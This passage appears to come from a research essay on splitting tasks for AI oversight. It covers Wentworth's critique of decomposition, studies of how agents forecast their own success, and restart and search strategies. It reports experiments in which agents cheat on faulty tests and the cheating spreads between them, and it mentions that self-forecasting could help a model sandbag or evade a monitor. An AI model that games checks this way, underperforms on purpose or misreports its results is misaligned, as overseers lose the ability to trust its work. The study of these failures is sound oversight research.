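Losing context can help. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when their own earlier errors are in the context, although models that reason at length before answering largely avoid this. *LEAD* (2026) describes a method that shows the model only the current state of a puzzle, so that old errors can't accumulate in its context. Meyerson and colleagues likewise gave each of their million moves to a separate model call. This works because the next move depends only on the current position of the disks and the known strategy. The Relay programmers had no comparably short summary of a half-finished program.

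### Wentworth's argument

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the Relay results should have surprised nobody. He presented the argument as a deliberately one-sided statement of intuitions, not a considered verdict, but it is a serious challenge. He began by observing that amplification and similar proposals build large organisations out of units that imitate people. Plenty of evidence about large organisations of people suggests that they split intellectual work badly, even when most of their members mean well.

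When a business needs a contract, for example, the owner knows what the business needs and a lawyer knows how to write contracts. Together they usually produce a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law, because neither knows which parts of the other's knowledge matter. This problem persists even though companies have had a strong financial incentive to solve it for centuries. An engineer made a similar point about product design, where the best answer to a problem with a laser is sometimes a different algorithm, which a specialist who sees only the laser can't find.

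Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, as on assembly lines and in competitive markets, but argues that supervising AI by decomposition requires nearly every problem to be divisible, including every subproblem produced along the way. If people can't split even one subproblem without missing something crucial, the whole attempt may fail.

However, a subproblem that nobody can split does no harm if some solver can handle it whole, and stronger solvers can handle larger pieces. Such a subproblem may also do little harm if the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The argument is strongest for something like a proof that an AI system is safe, where one missed consideration could reverse the conclusion, and much weaker for a pull request with independent parts.

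The argument is also about finding a good split, which is a separate question from whether one exists. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that every computable problem has a recursive decomposition. Ought gave a similar demonstration earlier with a question-answering program. After someone answered questions by hand about two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, the program could evaluate all later expressions automatically. But Wentworth points out that one could arrange people like the transistors in a computer and run any program on them. Each person's job would be trivial, and none of them would know whether the program was safe. Oversight therefore requires parts whose answers are meaningful to the people judging them.

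Recent experiments give some support to the view that good ways to split a task are hard to find. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) tested a system that lets a model divide tasks among copies of itself. Removing the human-written examples of how to split tasks cut scores by 70% on average. The models tested were open ones with at most 70 billion parameters, and stronger models may need less help. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 also split tasks better after seeing examples. The first split had an important effect on the final result, but the models often recovered from a bad one, whereas starting again would be much more expensive for a person who delegates to a large team.

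### Replies to Wentworth

Critics answered that AI trees would differ from human organisations in important ways. They argued that copies of one model have no careers to protect, so there should be less office politics. Wentworth replied that start-ups of about 20 people still had plenty of trouble coordinating, even though their members mostly shared a goal.

A better reply is that teaching a detailed working method to a human organisation takes more work with every person who has to learn it. When every position in the tree runs the same model, the designers have to develop the method only once, so they can make it far more elaborate. Wentworth accepted this point and said that testing it on people should be a high priority. It also fits the Relay results, where strangers had to invent conventions for their notes under a time limit.

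The critics also argued that small human teams may reveal little about what a very large tree of agents can do. After 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each, the system approximates a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ agents. Wentworth objected that human bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend any failing method by saying it will start to work at some enormous size. This objection seems right unless someone can say what the additional agents would do. Before Relay began, one critic had predicted that ten minutes would be almost hopeless for a harder problem, and expected the problem to take more than 50 times as long as a single person would need. The poor results gave anyone who expected this little reason to become more pessimistic about large trees.

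Another commenter pointed to companies, which regularly achieve things that no individual could. Wentworth answered that a hundred people get more done in a month than one person because they work a hundred times as many hours. The question is whether a group can still achieve such things when nobody is allowed to do a large piece of the thinking. Companies don't impose that restriction, and their employees can talk to one another whenever they find that the boundary between two jobs is in the wrong place.

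These replies are more convincing about lost context than about hidden difficulty. Identical copies with a well-designed method could write better notes, ask for missing facts and recognise one another's conventions. With a shared method, they might also remember to flag steps that look suspicious. But the copies have the same blind spots, so if one mistakes a two-week check for a ten-minute one, the others probably will too.

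## How AI agents misjudge hard subtasks and what they do when stuck

Shared blind spots would do less damage if an agent could predict which subtasks it would fail. It could return the check on simultaneous saves to the overseer, which could give it to a stronger model or a person. In three recent studies, AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task over many steps) predicted their own success.

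### Two ways a forecast can fail

Suppose a solver can do 70 of 100 leaves and gives each one a 70% chance of success. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help the overseer tell which 30 to reassign. They lack discrimination, the ability to give higher success probabilities to attempts that succeed than to those that fail. A solver that gives 99% to the leaves it can do and 98% to the others discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

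Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If p₊ is the forecast for a randomly chosen success and p₋ the forecast for a randomly chosen failure,

AUROC = P(p₊ > p₋) + ½·P(p₊ = p₋).

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

For hidden difficulty, discrimination matters more than calibration, because an overseer can correct poor calibration using past results. If an agent's 90% forecasts have come true 40% of the time, the overseer can read 90% as 40%. But this correction doesn't help the overseer find the hard subtasks if the agent forecasts 90% for hard and easy ones alike.

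### Forecasts made before starting

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them try. The models had to give their forecasts without any hidden reasoning, because they could otherwise have used it to solve the task first. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at telling the tasks apart, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

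In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1, and the model could do about half the tasks. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract offered. The models could see the results of their earlier contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It hadn't become better at telling which tasks it could do, but it had started turning down the ones it felt least sure of.

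Even after repeated failures, all the models kept predicting success more than half the time. Their decisions were close to rational given those forecasts. This is mildly encouraging for oversight, since it suggests that when failure is penalized, models will turn down tasks they predict they will fail. However, they predict failure too rarely.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used harder tasks, drawing 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. One agent attempted each problem, and separate agents running the same model estimated its chance of success. The first forecaster made its estimate before the attempt and could read the task and the existing code. A second saw the finished patch, and a third was told to look for bugs in the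 patch before estimating. None of them could run the tests.

| Model | Success rate | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after bug hunt | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

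The forecasts were far too high and barely distinguished successes from failures. Across all models and methods, 62% of the failed attempts had a forecast of at least 70%. An overseer who referred only cases with forecasts below 70% to a person would have missed most of the failures. The experiment with GPT-5-mini used a similar rule, with a threshold of 80%.

Asking several models would not have helped much. Before the attempts, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right about 38% of those.

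### Attempts that do not improve the forecast

Smékal's trial runs made forecasts of a task's cost much more accurate. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, however, forecasts of success had slightly worse discrimination after an attempt than before it, for all three models. None of these differences is statistically significant. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the experiment can't establish that seeing the patch makes forecasts worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

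One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the setting's correct internal name would be hard to know without outside documentation. The forecaster shown the patch gave 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task difficult.

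They also asked for forecasts a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each attempt. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending closer to its true success rate of 27%. But its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, because it lost confidence in successful and failed attempts alike, and slightly more in the successful ones. GPT-5.2-Codex also became less overconfident but got no better at telling successful attempts from failed ones. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

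Barkan and colleagues found a similar mixture when they asked ten OpenAI and Claude models to forecast their success after every action on 499 software problems. Only four of the ten distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting an answer than after their first action, though the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with each task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first helped distinguish those tasks from the rest, but their confidence on the other tasks slowly caught up. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without it.

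Cost and success probably behave differently because an agent can see a direct measurement of its cost but has to judge whether it succeeded. An attempt produces a lot of evidence about whether a subtask was hard, but an agent that misunderstood the subtask may misread all of it. A failed test or a rejected patch doesn't depend on the agent's judgement in this way.

Reviewers that looked for bugs predicted more accurately whether a patch was right, but they cost about twice as much. In one task, an agent had to make a library's search results include an extra identifier, and its patch requested the identifier from the database. An ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being right, but it failed. The bug-hunting reviewer had given it 25% after noticing that another part of the code would leave the identifier out of the results.

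However, some of this improvement comes from general pessimism. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that didn't, so they distinguished the two no better than before. A simple statistical correction of its ordinary forecasts gave much better calibration than the bug hunt. The other two models' forecasts fell more on failing patches than on working ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, 16 against 8 for Claude), but with so few tasks these differences could be due to chance.

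### Training an agent to expect failure

The forecasts in both studies came from prompting alone. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state with each action how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. The main test used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text. If the agent stated a probability c and the attempt's outcome was Y, 1 for success or 0 for failure, the reward for the forecast was

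1 − (c − Y)².

When the true chance of success is p, this reward averages

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²,

which is highest when c = p. With a true chance of 20%, for example, claiming 90% earns 0.35 on average and claiming 20% earns 0.84.

The agents' calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates after grouping similar forecasts, fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12 in four versions of the training. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement consists of learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always said 5.7% would have had a calibration error near zero. Its average squared error would have been 0.054, compared with between 0.044 and 0.054 for the trained agents.

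Discrimination also improved, but by less. For forecasts made in the first three steps, training raised AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The most confident tenth of these forecasts came true 56% to 66% of the time, compared with 49% before training and an overall success rate of 20%.

An agent can tell likely successes from likely failures by recognising which tasks are hard or which attempts at the same task are going badly. Hathidara measured these abilities separately and found that the gain from training in ALFWorld came from recognising hard tasks. The gain appeared at the first step, before the agent had received any feedback on its actions, where AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The agents became no better at telling good attempts at a task from bad ones. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training did improve this ability, but only during the first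 few steps.

Recognising hard tasks is the more useful ability for an overseer deciding who should get a leaf. The result suggests that a task's description and starting point contain some information about its difficulty that an untrained agent fails to report. In one check, the untrained agent gave an estimate of exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. Whether difficulty is hidden therefore depends partly on who reads the description and their experience with similar tasks.

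That experience is hard to provide for the leaves that worry overseers most. The training used repeated attempts at similar tasks and a program that checked whether each had succeeded. Like the run-time forecasts of Hutter and colleagues, it needs a long record of past results. If nobody can check whether simultaneous saves are safe, training can't reward a forecast for being accurate. A forecaster trained on people's approval could learn to predict approval instead of success.

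It is unclear how far these findings apply to the best models of late 2026. The newest models in the three studies were GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which all have stronger successors. The trend among Claude models gives some reason to expect progress, but more capable models did not reliably make better forecasts. In the step-by-step test by Barkan and colleagues, only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less overconfident as it worked.

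Better forecasts could also help a model that works against its overseers. A model can hide its abilities in a test by scoring a certain amount below its true level, but to do so it has to predict which questions it can answer. Barkan and colleagues expect today's overconfident models to miss their target score by enough for testers to notice. The same ability to predict its own success would help a model determine when it could evade a monitor. I still expect most overseers to want accurate forecasts.

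### Human working time as a guide

An overseer who can't rely on an agent's forecast might judge a subtask's difficulty by how long it would take a person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses this measure to group the tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

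Longer tasks were harder, but by less than one might expect. Agents completed 35% of undivided tasks of four to eight hours. If an overseer split such a task into two halves, each with an independent 46% chance of success, both would succeed only 21% of the time. The comparison is rough, because researchers choose which long tasks to delegate and the two halves of a real task probably tend to succeed or fail together. Still, it does not support the idea that cutting a task into shorter pieces makes it easier for an agent.

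The kind of work may affect success more than its length does. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. That 54-point gap is much larger than the 11-point gap between the two length bands. However, the figures by kind of work cover August to mid-October and don't include task lengths, so the monitoring tasks may have been shorter. Bai and colleagues found a weak correlation between human repair time and token use, which is clearer evidence that human time is a poor guide, though it concerns effort rather than success.

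A record of results by kind of work might be a better guide than human time or the agent's own opinion, and it requires no insight from the agent. Suppose an overseer has equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, and forecasts 79% for every task of one kind and 25% for every task of the other. The AUROC would be about 0.77, higher than any in the table above. This example favors the method, since these two kinds of work differ unusually sharply and Kaddour and colleagues used different tasks.

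OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March may not be due only to the agents' progress. If they were learning which tasks to keep for themselves, that would be good news for overseers, because experience could then reveal some of the hidden difficulty.

### Carrying on down the wrong branch

A stuck agent can report that it has failed, keep working, solve an easier task instead, or present a failure as a success. Continuing is tempting because a hard branch can look to the agent like a nearly finished one. In Hathidara's ALFWorld tests, the 20% of attempts that succeeded took only 5.7% of the steps, so failed attempts lasted about four times as long on average.

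In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 200 failed attempts by five agent systems that test computers for security weaknesses. In 42% of them, the agent had a sound approach but lacked a tool or the knowledge to use it. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but planned badly. Some agents committed to one approach too early, while others kept collecting information and never acted on it. Some forgot earlier findings, or completed each stage but couldn't connect the results.

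Better tools mostly fixed failures on tasks of one to three steps. On tasks of five to ten steps, 79% of the failures remained. Deng and colleagues trace the planning failures to a single cause: the agents couldn't estimate difficulty while they worked. An agent that doesn't know whether a branch needs three more steps or thirty has no good basis for abandoning it.

To test this, they gave agents a running estimate of difficulty, based on the expected number of remaining steps, the strength of the evidence so far, how much working memory was already used, and past success. The rate of planning failures fell from 58% to 27%, while the rate for missing tools didn't change. This is good evidence that difficulty estimates help. The claim of a single cause seems too strong, because forgetting an earlier discovery looks at least partly like a memory problem, and their full system includes a separate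 memory for such discoveries.

Many of the test problems were also built to have a solution, so when an agent gives up on one branch, another will work. In an overseer's task tree, another branch may not work, and abandoning the check on simultaneous saves leaves the verdict on the pull request incomplete.

### Easier tasks and false success

The library patch shows how an agent can solve an easier task than the one it received. The agent added the one line needed to request the identifier from the database, but it didn't get the identifier into the search results, which required understanding another part of the code. Nothing in the example suggests that the agent knew the patch was incomplete. Whether it knew makes little difference to the overseer, because the patch looks finished either way.

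Automatic tests make substitution more attractive, because passing the test can be much easier than doing the task. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which it defines as cheating to pass an automated check. The experiments used six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. The programming exercises included a defective test, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026). Agents couldn't properly complete this subtask, but they could report the problem, and they had instructions not to get around the test.

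When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Agents working alone under other conditions rarely cheated, so the rate depends heavily on what agents believe will count as success.

Models also differed widely. Newsroom America reports that in 84 trials Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and that it identified the test as faulty every time. So newer models can be very good at detecting at least one kind of impossible subtask. A faulty test is fairly easy to detect, though, because it contradicts the instructions and the agent can compare the two. The check on simultaneous saves contains no such contradiction.

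### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid's main finding is that agents copy one another. In one team experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work.

Catching cheats gave only limited protection against further cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the improper solutions, but 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated. Agents also carried the habit over to a new problem with no shared record, where 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

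Vaid then connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see its neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After Vaid planted a cheat, the overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds. Warnings from agents that followed the rules slowed the spread.

Agents have also cheated in a project that wasn't designed to study cheating. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. An agent facing an open conjecture may have nothing honest to submit. One agent found a way to exploit the grading program, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. About 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, while a quarter reported the problem.

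Mawer (2026) got a different result in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*. Mawer planted an approved test cheat in a code repository and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times, and no run copied the cheat. If the runs were independent, the true rate of copying in that setting is probably below about 1.5%. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work, not through the code, which fits Vaid's finding that labels and acceptance rules matter. But Mawer tested only one coding tool on one repository, and Vaid's results varied widely between models.

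None of the 200 runs removed the planted cheat either. The agents worked around this known fault instead of fixing it. This may be the more worrying half of the result for oversight, because an overseer might hope that later agents will clean up after earlier ones.

These experiments show that a task tree's need to share context conflicts with its need to keep false successes from spreading. The Relay programmers struggled because they had too little context. The obvious remedy is a shared record of everyone's work, but one agent's false success can then become a model for the rest. Strict factored cognition, where each worker sees only one subquestion, would prevent this, but the workers would lose the shared context.

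The spread of cheating also undermines calculations that treat leaves as independent. A vote among several agents can remove random errors, as in the million-step experiment, but it won't remove a cheat that all the voters have seen in the same record. An overseer who finds a cheat would have to reject it and also delete it from the record, and even then agents that had already seen it might repeat it elsewhere. Vaid's evidence comes from controlled programming exercises, most of which began with a planted cheat, so it shows how cheating can spread but doesn't measure how often it does in ordinary work.

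### Large jobs that agents have finished

Even so, agents have completed some very large tasks. They solved the Towers of Hanoi in a million steps without having to forecast how difficult each step would be, because every step was small and of the same kind.

Mathematical proofs are less uniform, because some steps take far more work than others. Even so, in September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by the company's staff finished the computer-checked version in 24 days.

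A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. An agent that is stuck on a step can't pass it off as finished, and its failed attempts take time but add no errors to the proof. Overconfidence does little harm here, because the checker will reject a wrong proof even if the agent is 99% sure of it.

The agents also started from mathematicians' published proofs of both theorems, which gave them a way to split the work and good reason to believe that every piece could be done. The main unknown was how much effort each piece would take. Some pieces were wrong as published, but the errors were mostly minor, and the checking exposed them.

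Without a complete check, an error in one piece can still invalidate others. The Rundown AI reports that on October 6 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others.

A checker also confirms only the statement it is given. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that statement is short and mathematicians can agree on what it should be. To check simultaneous saves the same way, someone would have to describe exactly how the database, the network and the new code behave. If they made a wrong assumption about record locking, the proof would be valid, but for a system the company doesn't run.

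## Finding out difficulty by trying, and what it costs

The agents that wrote the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could fail at a step many times and try again, because the proof checker caught each failure. An overseer can also use attempts at other work to measure how hard a subtask is. These attempts take effort, and they are informative only if somebody can recognise a failure.

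### Doubling the limit

Suppose a solver needs T hours for a subtask, but nobody knows T. The overseer sets a limit of one hour, and after each failure the solver starts again with twice the limit. If 2ᵏ hours is the first limit that is long enough, the limits add up to

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ < 2·2ᵏ < 4T,

because the previous limit, half of 2ᵏ, was less than T. For a nine-hour subtask, the limits are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, or 31 in total. If the solver stops as soon as it finishes, the total is 24 hours, and in general it stays below 3T.

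*Oblivious Medians via Online Bidding* (Chrobak, Kenyon and colleagues) proves that no fixed sequence of limits can guarantee a factor below four when the last limit must be used in full. Starting at a random point and multiplying the limit by e ≈ 2.72 each time lowers the average total to e times T, and no random rule can guarantee a lower average.

A forecast of T can reduce the cost further. Degryse, Zaakour and colleagues (2026), in *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding*, design limits that use a forecast without relying on it. By their formulas, a rule whose average cost never exceeds 4T, however bad the forecast, has an average cost of about 1.2T if the forecast is exactly right. If the forecast is slightly too low, the average jumps to about 2.4T, so an overseer should probably add a margin to the forecast before using it.

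In a task tree, the overhead can multiply. Suppose a leaf needs T hours and its parent keeps doubling the leaf's limit. The parent then needs up to 4T hours. Whoever oversees the parent doesn't know this either and keeps doubling the parent's limit, and after each restart the parent begins again with a one-hour limit for the leaf. The total can now approach 16T, and with d levels of restarts it can approach

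4ᵈ·T,

which is 1,024T for five levels. For this to happen, the work at every level has to fall just above one of the limits. If it instead falls anywhere between two limits, evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average factor is about 2.9 per level, or about 200 over five levels. That would still rule out most uses of a deep tree.

Storing finished answers avoids most of this repeated work, because a restarted parent can look up the leaf's answer instead of asking for it again. Pausing an unfinished attempt and resuming it later avoids the rest. However, stored work can contain mistakes, like the faulty line of code that stayed in Ought's longest relay until the last player stopped. A solver that starts over might avoid the mistake.

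### Restarts when the time needed is random

Doubling the time limit works badly if a subtask takes a different amount of time on each attempt. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) gives the example of a program that finishes after one second with a probability of 1% and otherwise runs forever. It needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success. If the limit starts at one second and doubles after each failure, 68 failed attempts take more than nine trillion years in total. Restarting the program every second takes 100 seconds on average.

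The overseer usually doesn't know that one second is the right limit. In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman published a schedule that does nearly as well without this knowledge:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each limit appears about twice as often as the next longer one, so every limit gets roughly the same total time. If using the best fixed limit takes ℓ seconds on average, this schedule takes at most a constant times ℓ·log ℓ. No schedule chosen without knowing the run times can improve on that guarantee by more than a constant factor. The program in the example would take a few hundred seconds. Ashur and Har-Peled found a simpler rule with a similar guarantee, which is to draw each limit t at random with probability 6/(π²t²).

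Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, tested Luby's schedule on a search in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and refined programs to control a simulated steel mill. The best time to restart was after 12 to 24 rounds of refinement, depending on the target score, and nobody could have known this beforehand. In simulations based on 52 real runs, Luby's schedule with a basic unit of five rounds took 1.1 to 1.8 times as long as the best fixed limit. With a unit of one round, it took up to 2.8 times as long, because it spent too much time on runs too short to make progress. The schedule therefore still works better with a rough estimate of how long a useful attempt takes. The simulator also scored every program, so the search could always detect success.

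Restarts have had mixed results with coding agents. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, studied agents that had up to 30 model calls to fix a fault in SymPy, a mathematics library. Restarting unfinished runs after 16 calls seemed to raise one model's success rate by 2.3 percentage points, but the gain came entirely from a single failed run. With a second model, restarting lowered the success rate by 42 points, because runs still going after 16 calls did better when allowed to continue. They couldn't determine statistically whether to restart in any of the 103 situations they compared, so the study is better evidence that restarts can be harmful than that they usually are.

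Jain and Vedam also show why a good failure detector isn't enough. Suppose half of all runs would fail, and a monitor correctly predicts 90% of the failures and 90% of the successes. The overseer restarts every run that the monitor expects to fail. That is half of all runs, made up of the 45% that would have failed and the 5% that would have succeeded. If restarted runs never succeed, the overall success rate falls by 5 points. If 80% of them succeed, it rises by 35 points. The overseer therefore needs to know how a fresh attempt would do with the remaining budget, which a forecast for the current attempt doesn't provide.

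Late restarts leave little of that budget. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares restart policies on 47 recorded agent runs. A policy based on the estimated value of each unfinished run restarted 30 of them, at step 7 on average, and raised expected success by 13 percentage points. Judgments by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 of which runs had gone wrong came at step 39 on average, too late for a fresh run to achieve much.

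### Which option to try first

An overseer may have several ways to settle the same subtask. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the best order in which to try them. In Weitzman's model, each option is a closed box with an unknown prize x and a known cost c of opening it. The searcher can open as many boxes as they like but keeps only the best prize. Each box has a reservation price σ, which solves

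c = E[max(x − σ, 0)].

A box's reservation price is the size of prize the searcher would already need to hold for opening the box to be only just worth its cost. The rule is to open the box with the highest reservation price next, and to stop when the best prize so far exceeds every closed box's reservation price.

The best option to try first can be the one that is worse on average. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two alternative technologies. Alpha costs 15 and saves either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is cheaper, less risky and better on average. But *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) explains that if delays cost nothing, alpha's reservation price is 70 and omega's is 140, so the company should try omega first. It then earns an average of 78, compared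 with 75 if it starts with alpha. Starting with omega is better because the company doesn't need to pay for alpha if omega succeeds, whereas omega is worth trying whatever alpha turns out to save.

When every option leads to the same result, the rule is to start with the one that has the highest chance of success per unit of time. Suppose a reviewer could try to settle the question about simultaneous saves by reading the database's documentation, which takes 10 minutes and has a 20% chance of giving the answer, or by building a test, which takes two hours and has a 60% chance. Starting with the documentation takes 106 minutes on average, and starting with the test takes 124.

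If the overseer needs every leaf and one failure would end the project, it makes sense to start instead with the leaf that has the highest chance of *failure* per hour. Suppose one leaf takes an hour and has a 2% chance of being impossible, while another takes ten hours and has a 50% chance. Starting with the long one takes 10.5 hours on average, and starting with the short one takes 10.8. People who begin with the easy parts of a project may therefore spend a lot of time on work that turns out useless.

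Weitzman's rule requires knowing a lot about the boxes. Weitzman notes that the model leaves out uncertain costs, related prizes and the option to abandon a project halfway, all of which are common in a task tree. Beyhaghi and Cai describe an extension in which inspection happens in stages, and the searcher recalculates the reservation price after each stage and can switch to another box. Related prizes are harder to handle. *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (2025) cites negative results on even approximating the best adaptive strategy when prizes are related.

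Some AI systems already use versions of the rule. *Re-FORC* (2025) treats each unfinished chain of reasoning as a box and extends the one that looks most promising. With budgets of at least 50,000 tokens, this can outperform a simpler method, but the simpler method is better below 25,000. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports that even small models can weigh the effort of checking against their uncertainty in a toy version of the problem, but that models struggle to do this without help in two more realistic tasks. When difficulty is hidden, estimating the probabilities is probably harder than applying the rule.

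### Splitting only what fails

An overseer can split a subtask only after a direct attempt fails, rather than planning the whole tree in advance. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that has to put a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house. Finding a mug might take one look or a long search, and nobody can tell which from the instruction. In ADaPT, an executor model first attempts the whole task. If it reports failure, a separate planner model splits the task into about three to five steps. The executor attempts each step, and the planner splits any that fail, down to a fixed depth. The planner also states whether the task needs all of the steps or just one, as when the agent could find a mug either on the counter or in the cabinet.

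Prasad and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on household tasks, online shopping and crafting items from recipes in a text version of the game Minecraft:

| Method | Household tasks | Shopping | Crafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attempt | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| Fixed plan, made in advance | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
| Repeated attempts with written feedback | 57.5% | 35% | 32% |
| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

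A fixed plan did no better than a direct attempt on household tasks and much worse on shopping. ADaPT's gain therefore seems to come from splitting the right parts, not just from splitting. ADaPT made about as many model calls as the method that repeated the whole task, so its gain didn't come just from making more calls. It also split harder tasks further. Its successful attempts used an average of 1.9 levels of splitting for recipes with two levels of ingredients, and 2.8 for recipes with three.

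If every task splits in two, failed attempts less than double the total number of attempts. Even if every attempt above the leaves fails, a tree with 1,024 leaves needs 2,047 attempts, compared with 1,024 if someone had planned the decomposition perfectly in advance. Whenever a direct attempt succeeds, the overseer can skip the whole branch below it.

GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so the size of the gains may not carry over. The more serious problem is that ADaPT relies on the executor to report whether it succeeded. These reports closely matched the true results on household tasks, where the environment describes the result of every action. Prasad and colleagues warn that models' reports may be less accurate on other tasks and suggest outside checks. The coding agents in the last section could barely tell their successes from their failures. If the executor finds no fault in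 the code for simultaneous saves and reports success, the planner never splits the check, even if it needs splitting.

### Learning from the work already done

Attempts can also improve forecasts for the rest of the tree. A simple method is to start the work, measure the pace and assume it will continue. If 20 of 100 leaves took ten minutes each, the other 80 should take a little over 13 hours. People who predict working times regard this method well because the data come from the same workers doing the same job.

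The method assumes that the remaining leaves resemble the finished ones. If one leaf takes two weeks, there is an 80% chance that the first 20 don't include it, even if the overseer picks them at random. The forecast will be worse if solvers choose the order and start with leaves that look easy. People can also misread their own results. When students solved similar Sudoku puzzles over seven days, many predicted that their next time would match or beat their best so far. One student ran out of time after an hour and still predicted a faster time for the next day than before.

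Structured group estimates are another option. In planning poker, team members write down their estimates and reveal them at the same time so that nobody copies. The people with the highest and lowest estimates explain their reasons, the team discusses them, and the process repeats until the team agrees or reaches a set number of rounds. In one software company, this reduced the median error from 50% to 33%. Discussion may help partly because teams remember more of the work. Software professionals who talked through a project identified more activities than they had alone. But discussion doesn't always help. Groups of students made more optimistic predictions than individual students did. A team of identical AI models would probably gain less than a human team because the models share blind spots.

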